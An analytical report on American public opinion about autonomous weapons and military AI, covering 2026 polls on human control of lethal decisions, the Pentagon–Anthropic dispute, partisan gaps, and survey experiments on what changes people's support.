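The model predicts a gap of about 1.5 points between the ratings that two people give the autonomous system if one is a standard deviation more optimistic than average about AI in general, the other is a standard deviation less optimistic, and they are otherwise alike. If they differed by the same amount in principled opposition instead, the gap would be about a third of a point.

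Principles may still matter even if their coefficients are small. The coefficients describe differences between people, and a belief that nearly everyone shares cannot explain much of why they differ. If all respondents agreed equally strongly that no machine should kill, the coefficient for that belief would be zero, however much the belief had lowered everyone's rating.

People who saw more risk in AI supported military AI more, contrary to what Jungherr and colleagues had expected. They suggest that people may see a dangerous technology as one their country cannot do without. That is possible, but some respondents may simply give high ratings to whatever they read. Such a habit would push all the coefficients upwards and hide part of the negative effect of principled opposition. It would also explain why principled opponents were slightly more favourable than others to the three uses without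 lethal force.

The link with optimism about AI is much too strong to dismiss in this way, though part of it may reflect overlapping questions. Two of the four supposed benefits of AI, helping governments manage crises and helping humanity deal with threats to its existence, are close to military purposes. A survey taken once also cannot show that changing people's view of AI would change their view of weapons. If it would, public support for giving weapons more autonomy would depend partly on what voters think of chatbots and job losses, which a wartime speech is unlikely to change.

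### What Americans mean by a human decision

In a Fox News poll of U.S. registered voters on March 20–23, 2026, more than three weeks into the Iran war, 93 percent thought a human should have to make the final decision on a strike that could kill people, while 7 percent would leave it to AI alone. At least nine in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents wanted a human to decide.

Other polls found smaller majorities. *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, reports that 79 percent of respondents said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Morning Consult ran that survey for ITIF on February 25. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *National Tracking Poll* (2026), which Morning Consult conducted on March 6–8, found that 73 percent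 wanted military policy to require a human operator's approval. But 15 percent of its respondents were unsure, while the two answers in the Fox News poll add up to 100 percent. Among the tracking poll's respondents who gave an opinion, about 85 percent wanted human approval.

People are less united about the weapons themselves. Nearly two-thirds of voters told Fox News they were uncomfortable with the military using autonomous weapons systems, but 52 percent of Republicans were comfortable. Since at least 90 percent of Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision, at least 42 percent of them must have held both views.

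An autonomous weapon is usually defined as one that attacks without any further human decision, so these Republicans seem to want two incompatible things. They may count the order to switch the weapon on as the final decision, much like the defence official who said that a human had "always been in the loop". Or they may be thinking of an advanced drone with someone still in charge. Either way, a president could announce autonomous weapons and tell them in the same speech that a human remains responsible, and many would see no contradiction.

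A badly worded question can cause similar confusion. Americans for Responsible Innovation asked whether AI-run weapons should "ever" be free to decide on their own when to kill someone in war, but offered answers from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", which do not fit a yes-or-no question. Twenty-nine percent agreed and 57 percent disagreed. Yet only 11 percent in the same poll disagreed that decisions about lethal force should involve meaningful human judgment. Some of the 29 percent probably misread the question, while others may have taken "ever" to cover rare emergencies.

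Support also depends on whether a poll asks about developing AI weapons or using them. Gallup found in 2025, before the quarrel with the AI company, that 48 percent of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39 percent supported it, although rivals' weapons affected the answers. ITIF's poll separated development from use. Only 21 percent wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, while 49 percent wanted it to research them without deploying them and 13 percent opposed even research. Yet 71 percent agreed that the country should research and develop such weapons to understand the technology and defend against enemies, even if it chose not to deploy them. An official seeking support for developing AI weapons and a critic of their use could therefore both cite this poll truthfully.

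One American poll found more opposition to AI that only picks targets than the nine-country survey would suggest. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51 percent of adults opposed the military using AI to select targets and 36 percent supported it. In the nine-country survey, Americans gave AI that identifies potential targets for air strikes an average rating of 4.85, clearly on the positive side of the scale. Quinnipiac interviewed people on March 19–23, after several weeks of bombing in Iran, so the war may have changed some minds. But "select" also leaves less for a human to decide than "identify potential", and the two surveys used different scales and methods of finding respondents.

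The youngest adults, who would presumably do much of the fighting in a future war, were the most opposed to AI target selection. Among those born between 1997 and 2008, 69 percent rejected it and 24 percent supported it. Americans born before 1946 favoured it by 47 to 32 percent.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the AI company Anthropic a deadline to allow the military broader use of its Claude models or lose a $200 million contract. According to Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), Anthropic refused to drop its conditions that the military not use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early March, the Pentagon formally labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

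Both sides gave the public cues. Hegseth argued that AI companies had a duty to support national defence without conditions. Anthropic had allies outside the industry. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) linked the dispute to a January Defense Department memo, which had apparently dropped a requirement about the judgment operators of autonomous weapons must be able to exercise. A bipartisan group of former defence and intelligence officials asked Congress to investigate the Pentagon's treatment of the company.

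Some of the polls came from organizations with a position on the issue. *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (Rocco, 2026) announced the survey by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group whose president was among the former officials who wrote to Congress. ITIF was more even-handed. It reports that its vice president, Daniel Castro, said companies have a role in setting limits but that standoffs between the Pentagon and individual firms were the wrong way to settle military policy. However, ITIF's press release overstates one result by saying that 50 percent of Americans regarded penalizing Anthropic as government overreach. That is the share among people who had heard of the dispute. Among all adults, 47 percent called it overreach and 29 percent thought it necessary for national security.

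Whatever the sponsor, more people sided with the companies than with the military, but the margins depended on the choices on offer:

- ITIF asked whether companies should be free to restrict their technology, including by banning its use for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, or should have to give the military full access to ensure national security. The result was 53 to 29 percent for the companies.
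- YouGov, polling for the *Economist* in March, set companies' right to restrict military use against the military's freedom to use AI tools any way it wants. Forty-four percent chose the companies and 25 percent the military.
- Change Research first asked about an unnamed company. Forty-two percent of registered voters said the company should decide, 17 percent said the military should be able to use the technology regardless, and 23 percent wanted a compromise.
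- Change Research also described the actual dispute, naming both sides. Forty-seven percent aligned with Anthropic and 31 percent with Hegseth.
- Americans for Responsible Innovation asked what the government should do if a company refused. Forty-one percent said it should negotiate limits or safeguards, 12 percent would require the company to allow the uses, and 16 percent would ban it from doing business in the United States.

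The last question had no option to leave the company alone, so its 41 percent may include both people who thought the company was entirely right and people who wanted it to make concessions.

All of this is also weaker evidence about autonomous weapons than it looks, because Anthropic's conditions covered surveillance as well. Demand Progress' *Voters Strongly Oppose Trump Admin's Plans to Use AI for Spying, War* (2026) reports a poll that asked about the two separately. Fifty-three percent of likely voters thought the government should not be able to compel companies to give unrestricted access to AI for military operations, and 66 percent thought the same about analysing citizens' personal data. The group's own views on privacy do not obviously explain the difference, since both questions were in the same poll. Some of Anthropic's supporters were probably more concerned about surveillance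 at home than about military uses of AI abroad.

### Did leaders' cues divide the parties?

The gap between Democrats and Republicans ranged from nothing to 64 percentage points, depending on the question:

| Position | Poll | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human should always make the final decision on lethal force | ITIF | 81 | 81 | 0 |
| AI is not yet reliable enough for life-or-death military decisions without human oversight | ITIF | 77 | 73 | 4 |
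| AI companies should be free to restrict how their technology is used | ITIF | 58 | 43 | 15 |
| Comfortable with the military using autonomous weapons | Fox News | 27 | 52 | 25 |
| Support the military using AI to select targets | Quinnipiac University Poll | 20 | 56 | 36 |
| AI companies should be able to restrict military use of their tools | YouGov | 64 | 24 | 40 |
| Align with Anthropic rather than Hegseth | Change Research | 78 | 14 | 64 |

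Republicans and Democrats agreed on the principle of human control and disagreed most when the question named a member of Trump's cabinet. This pattern fits the theory that elite cues shape public opinion. The three questions about companies seem to show this happening over time, as the gap between the parties grew from 15 points on February 25 to 40 and then 64 by the second week of March.

But these polls cannot show how much of the gap the cues caused. The three firms asked different questions, and ITIF surveyed adults while Change Research surveyed registered voters. Only Change Research's question mentioned Hegseth, so it gave a party cue even to respondents who had never heard of the dispute. Change Research's question about an unnamed company could have served as a comparison, but the published summary breaks the answers down by gender and not by party.

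The polls also include no measurement from before the quarrel. When ITIF ran the earliest one, the Pentagon was already issuing ultimatums. Democrats and Republicans may have disagreed about military AI for years. In Gallup's 2025 survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to think that AI would worsen risks to national security.

General views of AI can explain only a small part of the gap between the parties. In YouGov's poll, 52 percent of people who expected AI to harm society backed the companies, compared with 40 percent of those who expected it to do good. If every Democrat had expected harm and every Republican had expected good, and nothing else had mattered, the parties would have been 12 points apart rather than 40. Jungherr and colleagues found that optimism about AI was the best predictor of support for military AI, but they did not include party among the attitudes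 they compared.

Much of the rest could reflect distrust of the people in charge. A Democrat might want limits on the Pentagon because Trump runs it, without knowing or caring what any Democratic leader has said. Under a Democratic president she might oppose such limits, just as many Democrats changed sides on surveillance between 2006 and 2013. The war with Iran, which began three days after ITIF's poll, may also have made some Republicans more protective of the armed forces.

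In ITIF's poll, taken early in the dispute, 56 percent of respondents had heard little or nothing about it and 12 percent had heard a lot. If elite cues were shaping opinion, the gap should have been widest among the people who had heard most, and it should have grown among the same people as the news spread. To test this, a pollster would have had to interview the same group before and after the deadline. A simpler check would have been to name Hegseth and Anthropic in the question for a random half of respondents.

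### Since the spring

Leaders have continued to send mixed signals. In June Trump ordered the Pentagon to speed up its use of AI and rewrite its directive on autonomous weapons, while a Senate committee approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons during the year. The Iran war also gave critics a concrete case. Jungherr and colleagues note that the United States reportedly used AI to select targets there, which helped it hit an unprecedented number in a short time, and that reports of civilian casualties increased concern about relying on algorithms in combat. They cite a *Washington Post* article of March 4 that described Claude as central to the campaign. If so, the military was relying heavily on Anthropic's model while punishing the company, and was using it in a role that Anthropic's two conditions did not clearly rule out.

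It is hard to say whether any of this changed opinion about the weapons, because later polls have mostly been about AI in general. In July, YouGov (2026) found that 73 percent of Americans did not trust AI to make ethical decisions and 11 percent did. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an October poll by AP-NORC in which eight in ten wanted AI kept under human control. These answers suggest that people still want humans to make the decisions, as they did in the spring, but respondents may have been thinking of hiring, medicine or self-driving cars.

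In a second Quinnipiac University Poll, released on September 30, 52 percent of respondents worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. A government that promised to keep people in charge of its weapons would therefore address only part of the public's concern, since many Americans are more afraid of what people will do with AI. In the same poll, 86 percent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development.

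Americans have also become more pessimistic about AI. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026, and was 53 percent in September. If people do judge military AI partly by their view of AI in general, a government would find them harder to persuade now than in early 2025.

However, AI does not yet rank high among voters' worries. In the Fox News poll, 66 percent were very or extremely concerned about it, the same share as for an Iranian nuclear bomb, but 86 percent were that concerned about inflation and 80 percent about gas prices. Voters who want a human to control every strike may still choose a candidate for other reasons.

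## What changes people's minds about autonomous weapons in experiments

Polls show that most Americans want a human to approve each attack, but they don't show what would persuade people to drop that requirement. Researchers have tried to find out with survey experiments that vary the facts people read about the weapons, such as how often they hit civilians, who is held responsible for mistakes and whether other countries are building them.

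### Carpenter's survey and Horowitz's experiment

In 2013 Charli Carpenter, a political scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, added a question about fully autonomous weapons to a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans. She reported in *How Do Americans Feel About Fully Autonomous Weapons* (Duck of Minerva, 2013) that 55 percent opposed them, including nearly 40 percent who did so strongly, while 26 percent were in favour and 18 percent were unsure. Opposition was highest among active-duty troops, though a sample of 1,000 contains very few of them.

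Carpenter also asked people to explain their answers. Most opponents gave moral reasons, according to her article for Good Authority, and three of her four most common labels for their comments were "humanity", "moral conscience" and "civilians". Supporters talked mainly about protecting American soldiers. Hardly anyone suggested, as some defenders of autonomous weapons do, that the weapons might commit fewer crimes against foreign civilians than soldiers do.

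Her interest was partly legal. The Martens Clause of the Hague Convention on the laws of war appeals to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule exists. Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons say that public revulsion means the clause applies to them.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, published an experiment in 2016 in which respondents answered a version of Carpenter's question, some after reading reasons to support autonomous weapons. Among those given no reason, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Opposition fell when people read that the weapons would protect American troops, that they worked better than the alternatives or that rivals had them. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that autonomous weapons violate the public conscience.

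In a second post for Duck of Minerva, Carpenter objected that Horowitz's scenarios gave only reasons to support autonomous weapons. His respondents were not told that the weapons might malfunction, kill civilians or make wars more likely, although people in her own survey had raised such worries. In her view, he had measured how far people will depart from their moral views when an expert invites them to be practical, which tells us little about their conscience. She was right that the reasons were one-sided, but her statement that 50 percent remained strongly opposed after reading them is puzzling. It cannot be true of his respondents as a whole if total opposition started at 48 percent and then fell.

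Horowitz replied that he had never claimed to measure the public conscience. He had told some respondents that autonomous weapons were no more effective than others. Carpenter had already shown that people disliked the weapons, and Horowitz wanted to know whether anything would change their minds, so he left out a version in which the weapons were worse. He also pointed out that a person who dislikes all weapons will say she opposes autonomous ones, so a plain question mixes opinions about autonomy with opinions about weapons in general. Citing Zaller, he doubted that many people had a settled view that a neutral question could uncover.

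Horowitz's scenarios are one-sided, which is partly an advantage for predicting how the public would respond to a wartime announcement, because a government would choose the same kind of reasons. His experiment shows which way those reasons would push opinion if nobody challenged them. But critics would, and Kreps's experiment on drone strikes suggests that unfavourable reasons can also matter a great deal.

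### Fewer mistakes than a human pilot

Information about errors greatly changed people's answers in a June 2022 experiment. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023), in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, asked 999 Americans to imagine a United Nations-backed force fighting the Islamist group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village. Its commander could attack with a drone whose human pilot chose the target, or with one that used a computer program to choose it. Both would keep the troops out of danger, but both might mistake civilians for insurgents. Respondents said which drone the commander should use, and those who answered "neither" then had to pick one.

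The control group read nothing more about the risk, and only 7 percent chose the autonomous drone. Other groups read that the two drones had been equally likely to misidentify civilians in previous operations, or that the piloted drone had been somewhat or much more likely to do so.

The researchers compared the groups using odds, meaning the share who chose the autonomous drone divided by the share who did not. In the control group the odds were 0.07 / 0.93, or about 0.075. Learning that the risks were equal multiplied them by 2.011, to about 0.151. To turn odds back into a share, one divides them by one plus themselves:

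0.151 / 1.151 ≈ 0.13

The same calculation gives approximate shares for the other two groups.

| What people read about the risk to civilians | Odds of choosing the autonomous drone, relative to the row above | Share choosing it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing specific | | 7 |
| Equal for both drones | 2.0 times | 13 |
| Somewhat higher for the piloted drone | 10.2 times | 61 |
| Much higher for the piloted drone | 1.2 times | 66 |

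A modest advantage in accuracy was enough to give the autonomous drone a clear majority. A larger advantage added little support, and the difference between the last two groups could be due to chance. About a third of people still preferred the human pilot when he was much more likely to hit civilians. Some of them may not have believed or noticed the numbers, so the share who reject autonomous weapons on principle could be smaller.

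Telling people that the risks were equal may have helped because many assume the autonomous drone is riskier. When the researchers asked another 300 Americans to estimate the risk of misidentification, the average was about 55 percent for the autonomous drone and 37 percent for the piloted one. In that survey, each percentage-point shift in a person's estimates in favour of the autonomous drone raised the odds of choosing it by 3.6 percent. Closing the 18-point gap would therefore multiply the odds by 1.036¹⁸, or about 1.9, close to the doubling in the main experiment. However, that doubling was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded people who misremembered the risk they had read about.

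Even people who thought the risks were about equal usually preferred the pilot, so concern about error doesn't fully explain the objection. The autonomous drone's 7 percent is far below the 38 percent who supported autonomous weapons in Horowitz's experiment when he gave no reasons. The questions differed in several ways, and an important difference is that the Nigerian scenario offered a human-controlled drone that could do the same job. A government would have a stronger case if it could say that no such alternative existed, for instance because the enemy was jamming the radio links that pilots need. The Nigerian experiment cannot show how people would react to that claim, because its commander always had a piloted drone.

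Respondents also had no reason to doubt the accuracy figures. In a war, the figures would come from the armed forces, and opponents would dispute them. The researchers cite psychological work showing that people tolerate mistakes by humans much better than mistakes by machines. If so, one filmed mistake by an autonomous drone could reduce public support by more than statistics could restore.

### Responsibility and dignity

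Campaigners also argue that autonomous weapons create a "responsibility gap", since a machine cannot be held responsible for an unlawful killing and its commander may not have foreseen it. To test whether this worries the public, the researchers gave another group the version with equal risks and added that officers in the chain of command would be held responsible for any unlawful deaths. The estimated share choosing the autonomous drone was about 16 percent, compared with 13 percent without that assurance, but the difference was not statistically significant. A repeat with a larger sample found no effect either.

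When asked in a separate survey of 1,037 Americans, 57 percent thought it would be harder to establish legal accountability for civilians killed by an autonomous drone. Yet those who thought so were about as likely as other respondents to choose the autonomous drone. In the main experiment, only eight of the 216 people in the control group mentioned responsibility when they explained their choice. A president's promise to hold commanders responsible for the drones' mistakes might therefore address an objection that matters more to lawyers than to voters.

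The evidence on human dignity is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign an argument about it. They surveyed the same people again a month later, and 836 answered questions about dignity, including whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans and one about a machine that would execute prisoners. People who were more concerned about dignity were more likely to have chosen the piloted drone. But this link weakened among those who had read that the piloted drone made more mistakes, and it disappeared when the researchers weighted the sample to resemble the population.

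Moral objections still count. In the survey of 1,037 people, 71 percent saw no difference in dignity between being killed by one drone or the other, but 41 percent thought that killing by a computer program was less ethical, and that judgment predicted which drone people chose. Ordinary people may well have the moral intuition that philosophers describe without thinking of it as a matter of dignity.

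The reasons people give in polls are in almost the opposite order to those that move them in experiments. *Algorithmic Aversion?* cites a 2020 international Ipsos survey in which 66 percent of opponents said that autonomous weapons would cross a moral line, 53 percent that they would be unaccountable and 42 percent that they might malfunction. People may mention the most respectable reason first, or they may sincerely object to killing by machine but care more about sparing civilians. Someone who switches to the autonomous drone because it kills fewer innocent people has not necessarily put expediency above conscience, as Carpenter's criticism of Horowitz might suggest.

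### Other countries and other enemies

Most of these experiments put Americans in a conflict with terrorists or insurgents, and Americans may be more willing to see such enemies killed by any means. The same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann extended the work to Brazil, Germany and China as well as the United States. *Mind over Metal*, by Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, varied what people read about the risk of hitting the wrong targets and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

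People in all four countries reacted similarly to the information about risk, and the enemy's identity had no significant effect, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* The American results therefore probably do not depend on the choice of a terrorist target. But reading about an aggressive state in a questionnaire is a mild provocation, and the experiment did not test how people respond when they are angry about an attack on their own city. Chinese respondents were the most supportive overall, which agrees with their high ratings in the nine-country survey of early 2026.

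Information about the individual target may affect people's views more than which side he is on. Lushenko (2025), in *Dehumanization and Public Support for Emerging Technologies on the Battlefield*, describes two earlier studies in which Americans supported drone strikes most when they read nothing about the target's skin colour, sex or location. He and his colleagues have since run an experiment in the United States and Israel that varies how words and pictures present the target, and whether an operator or a machine makes the decision. If the earlier pattern holds, opponents of autonomous weapons would persuade more people with one victim's story than with a casualty total.

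### What other countries are building

A government at war could also argue that it has to keep up with other countries. Gallup tested this argument in its spring 2025 survey of 3,128 American adults, in which 48 percent opposed developing AI-enabled weapons and 39 percent favoured it. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* reported that support rose to 53 percent when Gallup asked respondents to suppose that other countries were developing such weapons. Strong support rose by 13 points, to 25 percent.

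This 14-point shift is weaker evidence of changed minds than it seems. On the first question, 13 percent were neither for nor against. If all of them had moved into support, the total would have been 52 percent, so people without an opinion could account for almost the whole rise. The totals do not show whether many opponents changed their minds as well. Gallup also seems to have put both questions to the same people, who could guess the purpose of the second.

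*AI on the Battlefield?* (2025) included an experiment in a survey of 2,500 Americans. Support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when respondents learned that rivals were already developing them, and also when they learned that allies were. The paper attributes its results to concern for security, but it is not obvious why an ally's weapons should make Americans feel less safe. People may instead find a weapon more acceptable once they hear that respectable countries are building it. Under either explanation, a government could increase support by pointing to other countries' programmes.

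However, competition from other countries did not reduce support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. People can want their country to keep up in an arms race and also want an agreement to end it. A president who used the enemy's drones to justify his own would not necessarily turn the public against a treaty.

Horowitz has made a stronger claim about the effect of rivals, saying that moral qualms "go away" when adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Gallup's figures don't support that, since nearly half of Americans still did not favour development. The figures also concern building the weapons, which Americans accept more readily than using them.

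### Blame after civilian deaths

Before their work on errors, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka ran an experiment for *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments* (2022). They described a strike that killed civilians and varied how autonomous the weapon was. The more autonomous it was, the less Americans approved of the strike and the less ethical they thought it was, but they blamed the commanders and operators just as much.

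By contrast, in three survey experiments on a representative American sample, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025), in *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, found that people blamed the drone operator less for civilian deaths as the machine became more autonomous. They also trusted him less. The two studies may be partly reconcilable, because the earlier one also asked about commanders. People might reasonably excuse the operator, who had less to decide, and still blame the officer who chose to use the weapon. But that would not explain why operators in the earlier study got as much blame as before, so the disagreement remains open.

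Zwald and colleagues also found that autonomy had little effect on how reliable people thought the system was. This is surprising because people in the 2022 risk survey expected autonomous drones to misidentify targets far more often than non-autonomous ones. Those respondents had to estimate the risk for both kinds of drone, which may have led them to look for a difference. If the public does not already think autonomous weapons are less accurate, a government has less to gain from trying to correct that belief.

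Neither study shows how much voters would blame a president, who would have announced the change himself. Voters who excused a drone's operator might well blame someone higher in the chain of command.

### Four ways of reasoning about the weapons

Carpenter's and Horowitz's findings fit together better if people oppose autonomous weapons for different reasons. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed?*, developed a theory of this kind and tested it with two waves of a large academic election survey. They argue that the stability of a person's attitude depends on whether she holds it as a moral conviction, and on whether she is concerned with what the weapon inherently is or with what happens when armies use it.

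Combining the two dimensions gives four categories of reasoning. In an earlier draft, Horowitz and Maxey (2020) named them moral instinct, moral outcome, operational outcome and technology skeptics. The table matches those names to the dimensions. Its objections are invented, and its last column is an inference from the theory.

| Category | Moral conviction | Concerned with | Typical objection | Likely response to "the war makes this necessary" |
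|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral instinct | Strong | The weapon itself | No machine should decide to kill a person | Rejects it |
| Moral outcome | Strong | Results | It will kill more civilians | Asks what it would mean for civilians |
| Operational outcome | Weak | Results | It won't work well enough to help us win | Accepts it if the weapon works |
| Technology skeptic | Weak | The weapon itself | Computers and guns don't belong together | Doubtful, but not firmly committed |

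Principled opponents object to the weapon itself. Those with a strong moral conviction should be the hardest to persuade. Technology skeptics also object to the weapon itself, but their objection is closer to distaste, and familiarity might weaken it.

People who hold a view for moral reasons can therefore still change their minds. A man who opposes autonomous drones because he fears they will kill children has a strong moral conviction, but he may demand the drones if he comes to believe that human pilots kill more. The opponents in Carpenter's survey who mentioned civilians could have been reasoning this way, while those who found the idea "creepy and inhumane" probably weren't.

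Horowitz and Maxey found that moral conviction was widespread, as Carpenter had said, but that opposition was mixed and some attitudes depended on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians. A government that says it needs these weapons to win is therefore making a different argument from one that says they will spare civilians. News that the enemy has autonomous drones should appeal to people who care about operational results, but it gives people who are worried about civilians no obvious reason to change their minds. Better accuracy could persuade both groups, which may be why it had such a large effect in the Nigerian scenario.

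Chan and Kurtis (2026), in *Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence*, designed an experiment to count the people who would refuse an AI system however well it performed. They planned to recruit about 1,500 American adults and ask half of them about AI weapons and the other half about AI judges, some with human oversight and some without. Each participant first chooses between human decision-making and an AI system with no stated difference in results. The researchers then offer an AI system that is 1 percent better, then 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent, and continue up to 100 percent with anyone who still refuses. A person who refuses every improvement in military success, civilian protection and cost is called a "never-switcher".

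Their design also tests how strongly participants hold their views. Participants can give up some or all of a small bonus to raise or lower a $100 donation to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. Because the bonus is at most 75 cents, giving it up is only a slightly better sign of strong feeling than clicking "strongly oppose".

### Autonomous weapons and the older taboos

People reject some weapons even when the results are the same. In January 2023, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (*Too brutal for war*, 2026) showed 1,046 Americans pairs of hypothetical American strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a war with Japan. The conjoint experiment randomly varied the weapon, the chance of success and the number of deaths, and participants rated their approval of each strike from 1 to 5.

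| Change in the strike | Effect on approval (points) |
|---|---|
| Cyber instead of conventional weapons | +0.06 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional weapons | −0.24 |
| Chemical instead of conventional weapons | −0.73 |
| Biological instead of conventional weapons | −0.76 |
| Nuclear instead of conventional weapons | −0.91 |
| "Many" deaths instead of "some" | −0.33 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
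| 95 percent chance of success instead of 65 | +0.18 |

The effect for cyber weapons is too small to distinguish from chance. Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties mattered most, but in these estimates switching to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons reduced approval more than raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount". When participants had to choose between a nuclear strike that was likely to succeed and a less promising strike with another weapon, 76 percent chose the other weapon.

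Strong aversion to a weapon also seems to make people less responsive to a strike's chance of success. Raising that chance from 65 to 95 percent added 0.27 points to approval of a conventional strike but only about 0.09 to approval of a biological one.

The experiment did not include autonomous weapons, and its results are only loosely comparable with those from the Nigerian scenario because participants were asked different questions. Even so, if Americans felt about autonomous drones as they do about nuclear weapons, a modest advantage in accuracy should not have won over most of them. Their aversion to autonomous drones looks more like their aversion to cluster munitions, which is real but matters less than whether there are "many" deaths or "some". Fewer than a third of the participants strongly supported a ban on cluster munitions, and opposition in the United States did not stop President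 Joe Biden from sending them to Ukraine.

Aversion to autonomous weapons could still grow stronger. Allison and colleagues note that long campaigns helped establish the norms against weapons of mass destruction, and that newer weapons may not yet have faced the same backlash. Autonomous weapons lack the near-universal treaty and the century of terrible associations that chemical weapons have, so a government that adopted them soon would face less resistance of this kind than one that waited until after a ban.

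### No test of a leader's endorsement

All these experiments vary facts about the weapons or the war, but none varies who supports the weapons. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to hear a president, a party or a general endorse autonomous weapons, so there is no direct test of whether the public would follow a leader on this subject.

The closest related research is on arms control treaties. Smetana, Vranka and Rosendorf argue that most people know little about arms control and judge treaties by simple ideas, which experts and politicians can build on to shape opinion, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New article on public support for arms control*. Rules for autonomous weapons are just as technical, so the argument plausibly applies to them. But the simplest idea about autonomous weapons is that a machine should not decide to kill, and a president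 who endorsed the weapons would have to work against that idea.

A direct test would not be hard to design. One group would read a neutral description of a new rule that lets drones attack without approval. A second would also read that the president supports the rule, a third would read that the war makes it necessary, with no source named, and a fourth would read both. Comparing the groups would separate the effect of the cue (the president's support) from that of the frame (wartime necessity). Further groups could read that a senior general objects to the rule or that the opposition supports it.

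Approval by the UN Security Council changed support for using troops by about six points. To have a good chance of detecting a difference that large between any two groups, researchers would need roughly 1,050 people in each, or about 4,200 across the four basic groups. That is far fewer than Golby, Feaver and Dropp needed to study the influence of generals.
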